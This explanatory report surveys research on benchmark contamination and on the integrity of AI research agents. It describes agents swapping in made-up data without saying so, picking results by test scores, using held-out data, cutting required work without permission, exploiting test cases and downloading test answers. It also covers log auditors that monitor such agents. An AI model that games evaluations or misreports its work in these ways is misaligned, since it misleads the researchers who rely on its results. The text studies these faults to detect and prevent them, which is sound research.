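Research tasks take much more work to recreate than arithmetic problems, so benchmark makers often reuse existing ones. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) turned 75 finished Kaggle competitions into a test for agents. An agent receives a competition's description and data and has 24 hours to train a model and submit predictions. It wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the competition's private leaderboard.

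Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set for MLE-bench from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. For a few other competitions, they used the original test labels, which were already public. Either way, the answers to the test items were on the web before the benchmark existed, so a good score on MLE-bench doesn't rule out contamination in the way that a good score on GSM1k did.

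The new split also makes the comparison with human contestants, who faced different test items, less exact. Chan and colleagues checked that an example submission scored about the same on the old and new sets. But some of the new sets are tiny. One task on kidney images had eight training samples, three of which became the test set.

To keep agents from using the public answers, the rules require them to produce predictions with a trained model instead of writing labels from memory, and forbid them to look at other people's solutions. A language model checked the logs of all medal-winning runs for violations. It flagged 14% of the medal-winning submissions by OpenAI's o1-preview as handwritten rather than produced by a trained model, but human reviewers judged every flag a false alarm. A plagiarism detector compared the submitted code with popular notebooks from the same competition and found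 no copying.

These checks can't catch an agent that remembers a winning strategy and writes fresh code for it. Chan and colleagues therefore ran two further tests, both with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In the first, they measured the model's familiarity with each competition as the average probability it assigned to each token of the competition's main page and five most popular discussion posts, many of which explain winning solutions. Familiarity did not correlate with the agent's performance. This is some evidence against a large benefit from memory, but well-known competitions may also differ in difficulty, which could hide such a benefit.

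In the second test, they rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any unnecessary text. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. Given standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0 points, the true rate could have fallen by about 2 points, or roughly a quarter of the medals. The agent may also have recognised some competitions from their data files, since they rewrote only the descriptions.

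Chan and colleagues conclude that contamination had little effect on GPT-4o's results, but they explicitly do not guarantee the same for later models. A stronger model may memorize more and use what it has memorized better, so developers would need to repeat the checks for each new model. Chan and colleagues suggest regularly adding new Kaggle competitions, which would allow a real comparison between old and new tasks.

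### Asking a model what it remembers

The familiarity test requires the probability that a model assigns to a text the researcher supplies. Chan and colleagues worked at OpenAI and could use GPT-4o's base model, the version before it is trained to act as an assistant. Outsiders can rarely run the test on a closed model, because the provider usually returns the model's answers but not these probabilities.

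Another test needs only the model's output. The researcher supplies the beginning of a file and checks whether the model continues it correctly. In early experiments by Chan and colleagues, GPT-4's base model reproduced several rows of a Kaggle data set on Titanic passengers after seeing the first few. This is strong evidence of memorisation, because the details of individual passengers are hard to guess.

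A failure in a completion test is much weaker evidence than a success, because an assistant model may decline to recite a text it has memorised, or may need a different prompt. Chan and colleagues had to give up on evaluating Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro because the service kept blocking its outputs as recitation. In a completion test, a filter like that could hide memorisation even if the model had memorised the whole file.

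A positive result does not show how much memorization raised a model's score. In the GSM1k study, models' ranking by the probability they assigned to the GSM8k text accounted for only about a third of the variation in their ranking by how much their scores fell on the new test. A model can also assign a high probability to a text it has never seen because the text is conventional.

### Splitting a benchmark by date

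If test items carry dates, an evaluator can compare a model's scores on items from before and after its knowledge cutoff. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes a test by Narayanan and Kapoor, who gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none of those added after that date. A gradual rise in difficulty would not produce such a sharp break.

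*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied a date split to scientific discovery. Liu and colleagues used a language model to extract the research question, the sources of inspiration and the main hypothesis from 1,386 papers in 12 disciplines, all published in 2024 or later. The tested models had to pick out from 75 candidates the papers that inspired each hypothesis, compose a hypothesis from the right inspirations, and choose the published hypothesis over a weaker one. To check for contamination, Liu and colleagues repeated all the tests on only the papers published after July 2024.

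The table gives percentage scores for six of the models, first on the full set and then on the later papers. In the ranking column, a pair counts as correct only if the model chose the published hypothesis in both orders.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Finding inspirations | Composing hypotheses | Ranking hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 45.7 → 45.2 | 53.4 → 53.2 | 27.0 → 35.0 |
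| Llama-3.1-70B | December 2023 | 44.9 → 44.3 | 50.9 → 50.7 | 8.2 → 13.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 41.6 → 42.4 | not reported | 77.7 → 79.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | 41.5 → 42.4 | 50.2 → 49.9 | 12.8 → 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | July 2024 | 44.3 → 43.7 | 42.6 → 41.1 | 13.7 → 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | not published | 44.8 → 43.8 | 53.8 → 53.4 | 76.4 → 72.4 |

Liu and colleagues describe the two sets of scores as very close and conclude that their method avoids contamination. The scores are close on the first two tasks, but several models gained 5 to 8 points on the ranking task. Contamination can't explain GPT-4o's gain, because the model's training data ends before any of these papers came out. The later papers were probably easier to rank, or the sample was small. Either way, a contamination effect of a few points could go unnoticed in this task.

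The comparison is also less sensitive than it looks on the other two tasks, because the full set includes the later papers. If half of the papers came out after July, the reported change is only half of the true difference between earlier and later papers. For GPT-4o and Llama, every paper came out after the cutoff, so neither set is contaminated and the result should be flat. Only a few of the models have a published cutoff in 2024. A better test would add papers from well before each model's cutoff, matched by discipline and journal.

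Publication dates only roughly indicate when a result became public. Scientists often post a preprint months before a journal publishes the paper, so an article from August 2024 may describe a result that was online in 2023. This affects the later set as well as the earlier one.

All of these models date from 2024. A model whose training data runs into 2025 or later may have seen any of the 2024 papers, so the July split no longer separates papers it could have seen from papers it could not. Liu and colleagues automated the extraction so that they could rebuild the benchmark from newer papers, and testing current models would require such an update.

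Some researchers create fresh items by altering old ones. Roig cites GSM-Symbolic, which turns arithmetic problems into templates with changeable numbers. Scores varied when only the numbers changed, and fell by up to 65% when the researchers added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't. Roig counts both results as signs of contamination. The second is weaker evidence, because a problem with a distracting clause is harder, and the fall may be mostly a distribution gap. Changing only the numbers can instead miss contamination, since a model that has memorised the solution method can still apply it.

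### From human contestants to agents

The Kaggle results are the best evidence that reusing a test set does little harm in practice, but they come from people with limited access to the scores. According to Chan and colleagues, Kaggle competitions often allow up to five submissions a day. At that rate, a contestant would need nearly three months to match the number of trials that Ning and colleagues' ten-agent team ran in a day. The 35,247 submissions in the largest competition also came from many separate teams, so no single team could learn from all of them.

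Roelofs and colleagues write that their findings call into question whether limits on test-set reuse make results more reliable. That goes further than their data allows, because if most of the competitions had such limits, the limits may partly explain the small gaps.

The contestant that most resembled an agent, a team in a Kaggle competition on data from the search for the Higgs boson, overfit to the public leaderboard. It led that leaderboard but finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the drop to the team's method, which by the team's own account was to adjust parameters semi-automatically to raise the public score. The team's public score peaked sharply at one setting, but its private score did not, which is a clear sign of fitting to the public data. The top scores were close, so the fall in rank makes the overfitting look more harmful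 than it was.

Agents may still overfit less than expected from the number of their trials, for the same theoretical reasons that people do. MLE-bench adds a safeguard by showing agents whether a submission is valid but not its score, so they have to guide their search with their own validation data. Only experiments on agents can measure how far those validation scores exceed the test scores.

Evaluators can still use the test set to select among results afterwards. On MLE-bench, o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% when one success in eight attempts was enough. The second figure fairly measures what the agent sometimes achieves, but identifying the winning attempt requires the test labels, which a user with a new problem doesn't have.

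Test set size also matters. Many agent benchmarks have far fewer than the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged a real risk of overfitting even though the tasks had stayed secret.

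## Experiments on how AI research systems choose benchmarks, metrics and results

Comparing old and new tests can show that a score is inflated, but not which decision in the research process inflated it. To study those decisions, Luo and colleagues gave two open-source research systems the same invented problem many times, changing one feature at a time, and recorded what the systems chose.

One of the two systems, Agent Laboratory, moves through fixed steps from literature review and planning to experiments and a written report. Its developers meant it as an assistant, and users can decide how often a person steps in. The other, The AI Scientist v2, writes a research idea to a file, then explores many versions of the experiment in a branching search. Both can produce a finished paper from a prompt without human help, and a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has accepted a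 paper by The AI Scientist v2.

### A task no model has seen

In the invented task, each example is a row of symbols, and each symbol is one of four shapes in one of four colours. A rule labels a row "accept" if it meets all of several conditions and "reject" otherwise. For example, the rule might accept only rows that contain exactly three triangles, have a red symbol in fourth place and have an even number of squares. The system gets labelled rows but not the rule, and has to train a classifier that labels new rows correctly.

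Luo and colleagues made up the rules and generated the rows, so no language model can have seen the items or their labels in training. The items are also not based on any published document, and no later event settles their answers. This rules out direct, derivative and temporal contamination. A model will still know standard ways to classify sequences, but a research system is supposed to have that knowledge.

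Using invented data also prevents popularity from influencing a system's choice, because nobody has written about these data sets. A system that picks a famous, easy benchmark may do so because it is easier to score highly on, or just because most papers use it.

### Choosing benchmarks

Luo and colleagues tested benchmark choice with 20 data sets of rising difficulty. Each increase in difficulty came from a more complex rule, longer rows or a wider range of symbols. Every set had a random five-letter name, and the order of the list changed in each run. The prompt asked the system to choose four sets. In one condition, the system also saw an earlier best score for each set, which was higher for the easier ones. The researchers stopped each run once the system had chosen, which let them do 1,000 runs per system in each condition.

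Without the scores, The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices fairly evenly over the five difficulty levels, with 18.0% from the easiest. With the scores, 47.1% of its choices were from the easiest level, and the share of hard sets fell from 18.2% to 9.0%. These percentages leave out most of the runs, because only about a third of the system's idea files named a benchmark, although the prompt required it.

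The displayed scores must have caused the shift, because nothing else differed between the conditions. The reason for their effect is less clear. The system chose before running anything, so it can't have picked the sets on which its own method had done well. An easy set makes a high score likely, but it doesn't make the earlier best score easy to beat, which was the goal given in the prompt. The prompt also included an instruction to justify the choice partly by how the benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths". That is close to asking for a favourable selection, and a more neutral prompt might have produced a smaller shift.

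Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four benchmarks on the list, regardless of difficulty. It did so in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, and nearly as often (79.6%) when the scores were missing. A random choice would pick exactly those four about once in 4,845 runs. Favoring the top of the list did no harm here because the order was random. Users' lists usually aren't in random order, and if a user puts easy or familiar benchmarks first, the system will report results on those.

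### Replacing the test data

The leakage test relies on a ceiling that a system's score should not exceed unless it uses the test labels. Luo and colleagues took a data set with 20,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test rows and flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. They flipped labels in all three parts in half of the runs, and only in the validation and test data in the other half. A classifier that has learned the hidden rule perfectly disagrees with every flipped label, so it scores 80% or 70%. A clearly higher score would require information about which test labels are wrong, which only the test labels contain. The systems were not told about the noise, but the prompt gave the ceiling as the earlier best score.

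The results tables list 20 runs for each system, with five repeats per setting, although the text gives four. Luo and colleagues found no case in which either system had trained on test data, yet six runs scored above the ceiling. Agent Laboratory exceeded it once, scoring 71.0% against a ceiling of 70%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it five times, scoring 80.3% against 80%, 97.5% against 70%, and 100% in three runs.

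The generated code explained these scores. The systems had been given a script for loading the full data, but in these runs they took a subsample or made up new rows. A random subsample still contains flipped labels, so a score on it can exceed the ceiling only by chance. With 1,000 test rows instead of 10,000, chance typically moves a score of 70% by about 1.4 points, enough to explain Agent Laboratory's 71.0%. Chance can't plausibly explain 100%, because even 20 random rows would be free of flipped labels only about 1% of the time at the lower noise level. In two of the three perfect runs, the training labels were clean, so the system may have built a test set from training rows. In the third, and in the run that scored 97.5%, every part of the data was noisy, so the scores likely came from made-up rows.

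Suppose a system writes 1,000 rows and labels them with a rule it has just made up. None of the labels are wrong, so label errors no longer limit the score, and the rule may be simple enough for the classifier to learn completely. The score of 100% then correctly measures accuracy on a task nobody requested, but the system reports it under the name of the original data set. This is benchmark drift within a run, and keeping the test set private would not prevent it.

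In a seventh run, Agent Laboratory also made up a data set, but its score of 66% was too low for the ceiling to expose the replacement. Luo and colleagues found it in the code. In the logs, the system gave faster training or prototyping as its reason. The papers from both Agent Laboratory runs did not mention the change, and neither did some papers from The AI Scientist v2.

According to Library Learning Space (2026), Shah told a conference on research integrity in May 2026 that both systems had been "making up data". NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected. The experiment better supports Shah's description. Systems trained real classifiers on invented rows, but the experiment didn't test whether disappointing results led them to invent data.

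The ceiling also limits what the experiment can show about leakage. A classifier that reaches 60% without the test labels could gain 15 points from them and still stay under 80%. Seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 54%, hardly better than guessing, so even large gains could have gone undetected. The result is good evidence against wholesale training on the test rows, but weak evidence against subtler uses of them.

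### Choosing metrics

To find out whether the systems report whichever metric flatters them, Luo and colleagues invented two equally reasonable ones. Both are weighted accuracies:

weighted accuracy = (total weight of the correctly labelled rows) / (total weight of all rows)

Shape-weighted accuracy weights each row by the number of different shapes in it, from 1 to 4, and colour-weighted accuracy weights it by the number of different colours. The two metrics agree almost exactly on clean data. The researchers made them diverge by flipping 30% of the test labels among rows with all four shapes, or among rows with all four colours. With noise in the four-shape rows, a simple baseline classifier scored 68.0% on the shape-weighted metric and 71.5% on the colour-weighted one. With noise in the four-colour rows, it scored 66.6% on the shape-weighted metric and 61.6% on the colour-weighted one.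 An opportunistic system would therefore report colour-weighted accuracy in the first case and shape-weighted accuracy in the second.

Neither system did this consistently. When the prompt listed the shape-weighted metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering one. It chose the metric while planning, before it had any results. When the prompt listed the colour-weighted metric first, Agent Laboratory reported both metrics in 17 runs and only the shape-weighted one in the other three. The shape-weighted metric was the more flattering one in all three, which is consistent with opportunism, but the difference between three runs in ten and none in ten could easily be chance. The AI Scientist v2 reported only the shape-weighted metric in two runs, but these are evidence against opportunism because that metric was the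 less flattering one in both.

In 16 of its 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used neither metric and reported something else, such as training loss or a measure of its own. This didn't clearly violate the prompt, which called for metrics "like" the two it named. But the results are useless for the comparison the user wanted, since a training loss can't be compared with an earlier best accuracy.

### Choosing which result to report

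Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both try many experiments and then use a language model to judge which one to carry forward. In Agent Laboratory, the judge scores each candidate between 0 and 1, and the system continues from the highest. In The AI Scientist v2, the judge sees all the candidates together and picks one. The judge in either system can usually see the test scores.

Luo and colleagues tested how much the test scores influence the choice of candidate. From each of 20 research projects per system, they took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then made a second version with the test scores inverted, so that the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test score and vice versa. A judge that did not use the test scores would choose the same candidates in both versions. The researchers ran each version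 ten times per project, for a total of 200 trials per system and version.

| Candidate's rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, inverted test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, inverted test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
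| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst candidate until that candidate had the best test score, and then picked it in 49.0% of trials. Its choices also cluster at the two ends of the table. Apparently the judge mostly followed either the test scores or the other scores, and rarely balanced the two. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less.

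The 200 trials are weaker evidence than 200 independent trials would be, because the ten repeats of each project use the same five candidates. In the worst case, all ten repeats would give the same answer, leaving effectively 20 observations per condition. The result for The AI Scientist v2 would then be about ten projects against none, which is very unlikely to be chance. Agent Laboratory's rise from 1% to 10% would be about two projects against none, which could be chance. Its drop in choices of the best candidate, from 78.5% to 43.5%, is somewhat less likely to be chance.

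In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a short talk about the study, Kasirzadeh says that the systems do peek at test data. That contradicts the result of the leakage test, unless the remark refers to this selection step, which does use test scores.

The experiment measures a preference, and how much that preference inflates reported scores depends on the case. If five classifiers each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, the best of them will score about half a point too high on 10,000 test rows and about two points too high on 500. This inflation is modest for a single choice, but the systems then improve the chosen candidate and select again, so adaptive overfitting can add to the error. Hiding the test scores from the judge would guard against both problems.

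Inverted scores are also an extreme case. Validation and test scores normally agree fairly well, so letting a judge see both does little harm. But a careful researcher would suspect a bug if a model did badly on training and validation data and brilliantly on the test, and the AI Scientist v2 chose that model about half the time.

### What an auditor can see

Most of these faults are invisible in the finished paper. To measure how much the logs and code help detect them, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each of the four faults, half with the fault and half without, so guessing would be right half the time. They asked a language model, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the fault was present. It was given either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code, plus a list of signs to look for.

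| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than chance. With logs and code, it found 78.3% of the faults but also flagged 30.0% of the sound projects. These false alarms matter more in practice than in this balanced sample. If one paper in ten had a given fault, a journal that audited 1,000 papers would get about 350 alarms, of which only about 78 would be correct. At this accuracy, an alarm justifies having a person check the logs but is not enough to reject the paper.

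Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require both logs and code. Their results support requiring the two together, but they did not test either one alone, so the contribution of each is unknown. Leakage and metric misuse hardly occurred naturally, so the researchers planted them, for example by changing the code so that the training set included the test set, and then edited the logs to match. Planted faults are probably easier to find than ones that develop over a long run. The published instructions for detecting post-hoc selection end, apparently by mistake, by asking whether the paper involves data leakage. If the auditor received that wording, its 70.0% on post-hoc selection may be too low.

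*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditor on faults that nobody had planted. Seventeen AI researchers marked the integrity violations in 60 agent runs, which averaged almost 800 steps. In the auditor, one agent goes through the log piece by piece and proposes violations, and a second agent, built on a different language model, checks each proposal against the evidence. The auditor found 83.3% of the violations the experts had marked, and 87.1% of its own findings matched theirs. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because this auditor had to locate specific violations instead of answering yes or no about a whole project. They suggest, however, that newer models and a second check can make log audits considerably more reliable.

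Missing materials can also limit an audit. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) set out to compare agent-written reports with their code, starting from 188 published repositories. It excluded 92 as impossible to verify, 79 of them because a data set or a trained model was unavailable. Luo and colleagues had complete records because they ran the systems themselves.

In a much larger project, 936 agents in human-operated laboratories wrote and reviewed 936 studies over twelve weeks. Again, reviews that ran the code on the data caught flaws that reviews of the text had missed, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that the agents also kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. Such a ledger would expose a score computed on replaced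 data if someone checked which data the file used.

### The developers' replies

The developers didn't dispute the results. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said the "core findings are worth taking seriously", according to NDTV's account of a report in the magazine *Science*. He added that such systems already come with many disclaimers that humans need to oversee every stage. Jeff Clune, one of the developers of The AI Scientist, agreed and said his team doesn't advocate publishing the outputs as they are.

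Oversight is a fair answer to the charge that the systems are unfit to work alone, but it only helps if the person overseeing them reads the logs as well as the draft. Someone who reads only the draft, however carefully, is in roughly the same position as the auditor that saw only the paper. That auditor was a language model, so an experienced reader might do better, but any reader would have little evidence of a replaced data set if the paper didn't mention it. Schmidgall later co-led the 936-agent study, whose code, data and reviews are all public.

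### Newer systems

Both systems in the experiments used language models that are now old. The AI Scientist v2, for example, wrote its code with o3-mini because its default model had been withdrawn. Nobody seems to have repeated the four tests exactly on 2026 systems, but two studies from October 2026 looked for similar faults in newer agents.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions that the papers' own authors had proposed. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check. A single violation was enough to fail, but the agents had received the rules in advance. The most common violation, found in 90 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In 23 submissions, the agent had used held-out data during development, the violation closest to leakage and to selection on test scores.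 The researchers also read the logs of 64 runs and found that in 21 of them the agent had cut down the required work without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or substituting an easier comparison. The undeclared subsampling in the earlier experiments was a similar fault.

GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents passed on none. Three of those six were earlier Claude models, so honesty in reporting seems to improve with newer models. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its own high pass rate needs confirmation from another judge.

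Siow and colleagues applied their auditor to 300 runs by six combinations of model and harness. It found that 48.3% of runs on tasks with a score to optimise had exploited the test cases or gamed the evaluator. Almost all of these runs were on MLE-bench tasks, where the rate was 88%. These figures imply a rate of only about 8% on the other set of optimisation tasks.

This high rate contrasts with the systems that never peeked, but the conditions were different. Siow and colleagues deliberately left the held-out test files in the agents' workspace and told the agents not to use them for developing the method, so that any misuse would show up in the logs. The result shows that current agents often break such a rule when they can, but it doesn't show how often they would go looking for test data that was out of reach.

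Neither study changed one feature at a time, so they show how common the faults are but not what triggers them. Siow and colleagues did test one remedy, in which an auditor monitors the run and tells the agent about violations while it can still correct them. In 60 pairs of runs, this reduced the average number of violations left at the end from 14.9 to 9.4. Most of the reduction was in fabricated or misused citations and misreported results, and it came mainly from open-ended research tasks rather than tasks with a score to optimise.

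## Experiments that change the feedback a research agent receives

A research agent can try hundreds of changes and keep only those that raise its validation score. Two teams tested whether such a long search harms the result. They changed only what the agent learns about the validation data. Both found little harm from the search itself, as long as the evaluator kept the labels and computed the scores.

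### A gap that looked like overfitting

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) described a research agent as a search through candidate solutions. The agent has a set of moves, called operators, such as improving or debugging a solution, and a search policy that decides which candidate to work on next. The best combination they tested raised the medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7% on an easier subset of MLE-bench, a benchmark made from old Kaggle competitions.

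They found a gap of similar size at the end of the run, when the agent submits the candidate with the best validation score. Choosing the candidate with the best test score instead raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Meta by many of the same people. The usual explanation was overfitting, because the agent had used the same validation data to guide the search and to pick the final candidate.

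Part of this gap would exist without any overfitting, because selecting by test score favors candidates that happened to do well on that test set. Suppose a run ends with 20 classifiers that each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. On 1,000 test examples, the best of them will score about 82.4% on average, while a classifier chosen by validation score will average 80%. This 2.4-point gap appears even though no candidate has overfitted and none is truly better than the others. A gap of that size can decide whether an entry near a medal threshold wins a medal.

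In long runs, test performance peaked early and then fell as the search went on. This decline was harder to dismiss, and it is what one would expect if the agents were fitting the validation data more and more closely.

### One fixed split and outside scoring

In the earlier systems, agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own results, so two candidates' scores could come from different data and different code. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that this inconsistency explained the decline, and they built a new system, AIRA2, partly to test that.

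AIRA2 keeps a population of solutions and has eight workers, each with its own GPU, the type of processor that trains the models. Whenever a worker is free, the system gives it an existing solution to improve, favouring those with high scores, or occasionally two solutions to combine. Evaluation follows a fixed protocol:

1. Before the search, the system randomly divides the competition's labelled training data into 80% for training, 10% for search and 10% for final selection. It keeps this split for every candidate and every repeat of the run.
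2. The agents see labels only for the 80%.
3. When an agent submits a solution, the system runs it in a separate software environment and scores it on the search data. The agent sees that score and never reports one of its own.
4. After the search, the system submits the candidate with the best score on the selection data, which had no influence on the search.

To measure the protocol's effect, Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 without it, so that the agents again chose their own splits and reported their own scores. Both versions worked on 30 MLE-bench competitions for up to 72 hours. The outcome was the final entry's percentile rank on the competition's leaderboard,

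P = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of entries and R is the agent's place. First place gives 100 and last place gives 0.

| Search time | Percentile rank with the protocol | Percentile rank without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

Each rank has a standard error of roughly 4 points, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Hambardzumyan and colleagues state gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours in their text, but the figures from their table are 15.0 and 19.7. The reason for the mismatch is unclear. The medal rates in the same table are consistent with 90 runs with the protocol but 101 without it, so the text and the table may draw on different selections of runs. The protocol clearly helped according to both sets of figures.

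The protocol helped even though it withheld a fifth of the labelled data from training. The paper's headline ranks of 81.5 and 83.1 come from a newer language model, and the paper reports no comparable results without the protocol.

The two versions were already 16.5 points apart after three hours, and the difference grew by only about 3 more points by the end. If long search had caused the damage, they should have started close together and drifted apart. The version without the protocol also barely declined in the last two days, when its rank went from 56.8 to 56.3, so it mostly just stopped improving. However, eight workers get through about a day of single-GPU search in three hours, so some damage could have built up by then.

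### How unstable scores stall a search

Scoring all candidates on the same data matters because differences between test sets can put a worse candidate ahead. Suppose one classifier has a true accuracy of 80% and another 79%, and the evaluator scores each on its own random set of 500 examples. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and their difference has a standard error of about 2.6. Since the true difference is 1 point, the worse classifier scores higher about 35% of the time.

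If both classifiers face the same 500 examples, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and much of the luck cancels. For two scores with standard errors s₁ and s₂ and correlation r, the standard error of the difference is

√( s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂ )

If the classifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.8, this falls from 2.6 points to 1.1. The worse classifier then wins about 19% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties.

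The effect is larger in a long search, because the agent compares each new candidate with the best score so far. Suppose the agent has tried 50 classifiers that all have a true accuracy of 80%. If each is scored on a separate set of 500 examples, the best score will be about 84% by chance. A new classifier with a true accuracy of 82% would beat that score only about 15% of the time, so the agent would usually discard a real improvement. If all the classifiers were scored on one shared set, with the same correlation as before, the new classifier would beat the best score about 60% of the time. Unstable scores can therefore stall a search even without overfitting.

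A bug can do the same in a single step. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe evaluation code that produced a perfect validation score on any split of the data. No later candidate can beat a perfect score, so the search makes no further progress.

Bugs and inconsistent procedures may have mattered more than lucky splits. The team gives five-fold cross-validation as an example of what agents did without the protocol. This method divides the training data into five parts and tests on each in turn. Every training example is used for testing once, so the result should depend less on luck than a result from a single 10% sample. However, the comparison is stable only if every candidate goes through the same correct procedure.

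A fixed set also has drawbacks. The luck that all candidates share stays in the winner's score, and adaptive overfitting is easier than with a new split for each candidate. The protocol uses a fixed set anyway because it makes comparisons steadier.

### Noise or memorisation

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested how much overfitting remained under the protocol by choosing the final entry in two ways, either by its score on the search data or by its score on the untouched selection data. If the agents had overfitted the search data, the first method should pick entries that do worse on the test. The two methods gave nearly the same results, and test performance kept rising for 72 hours with both. Choosing by test score would have added only about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72. The team concluded that noisy evaluation, not memorisation of the data, had caused the decline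 in earlier systems.

Rising test performance shows that any overfitting was smaller than the real progress, but it doesn't rule overfitting out. An agent's search score could rise by 5 points while its true accuracy rose by 3, and its test results would still improve. The difference between search scores and test scores would measure overfitting more directly.

The protocol also hid the labels when it fixed the split. Agents that have the validation labels can train on them or study individual errors, which lets them overfit more than scores alone would. If the earlier agents did this, hiding the labels would have stopped it, and the results would look much the same. The experiment shows that the whole protocol works, but it doesn't separate the effects of stable data, hidden labels and outside scoring. Only the separate selection data was tested on its own, and it made little difference.

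Hiding the evaluator's copy of the labels also doesn't help if the agent can find another copy. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. When they read the code by hand, they found integrity problems in five of the 11. In one, the agent had downloaded the test answers from a public repository. All five involved public data sets or pretrained models. The other six came mostly from tasks on molecules and forecasting, where the agent trained its models from scratch.

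### Validation gains that mostly carry over

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) directly measure the difference between validation and test results. They ran six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, three times each, with 100 experiments per run. The tasks ranged from protecting privacy to learning from few examples. All the agents used GPT-5.4 and the same software for editing code and running experiments. The agents saw only validation scores, and the evaluator tested the candidate with the best validation score once, at the end.

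Because the tasks use different metrics, Zou and colleagues express each improvement over the starting code as a share of the metric's full range. For example, a rise in accuracy from 60% to 79% is an improvement of 0.19. The validation-test gap is the absolute difference between the improvements on the validation and test data.

| Agent | Mean test improvement | Mean validation-test gap | Gap as a share of the improvement |
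|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 0.025 | 13% |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.033 | 17% |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.027 | 15% |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.045 | 30% |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 0.036 | 27% |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 0.040 | 30% |

Every agent's average gain on unseen test data was at least three times its average gap, so most of the progress was real. But the gaps don't measure how much the agents overfitted. They are absolute differences, which count results that were better on the test data than on the validation data the same as results that were worse, so sampling error alone produces a gap. Some tasks also concern generalisation to new kinds of data, so their test data probably differs from the validation data by design.

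Runs with larger gaps did not end with worse test results. The correlation between gap size and test result was slightly positive (0.097) and not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that overfitting wasn't limiting the agents' performance, because a run with a large validation gain also has more room for a large gap.

The agents also kept finding useful changes until late in their runs. Autoresearch, Karpathy's loop that keeps or undoes each change, reached its best validation score at experiment 91 of 100 on average. The evaluator tested only the final choice, so nobody knows whether a candidate from experiment 50 would have done better on the test.

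### Short summaries and one-bit feedback

Bertran and colleagues restricted how much information could pass from the validation data to the final model. They used eight data sets, which covered census incomes, synthetic gene-expression data, the sentiment of short texts, two kinds of image classification, image generation, language modelling, and predicting which of two answers people prefer. The agents, all based on Claude Opus, were given a neutral instruction to try various approaches and choose among them using the metric.

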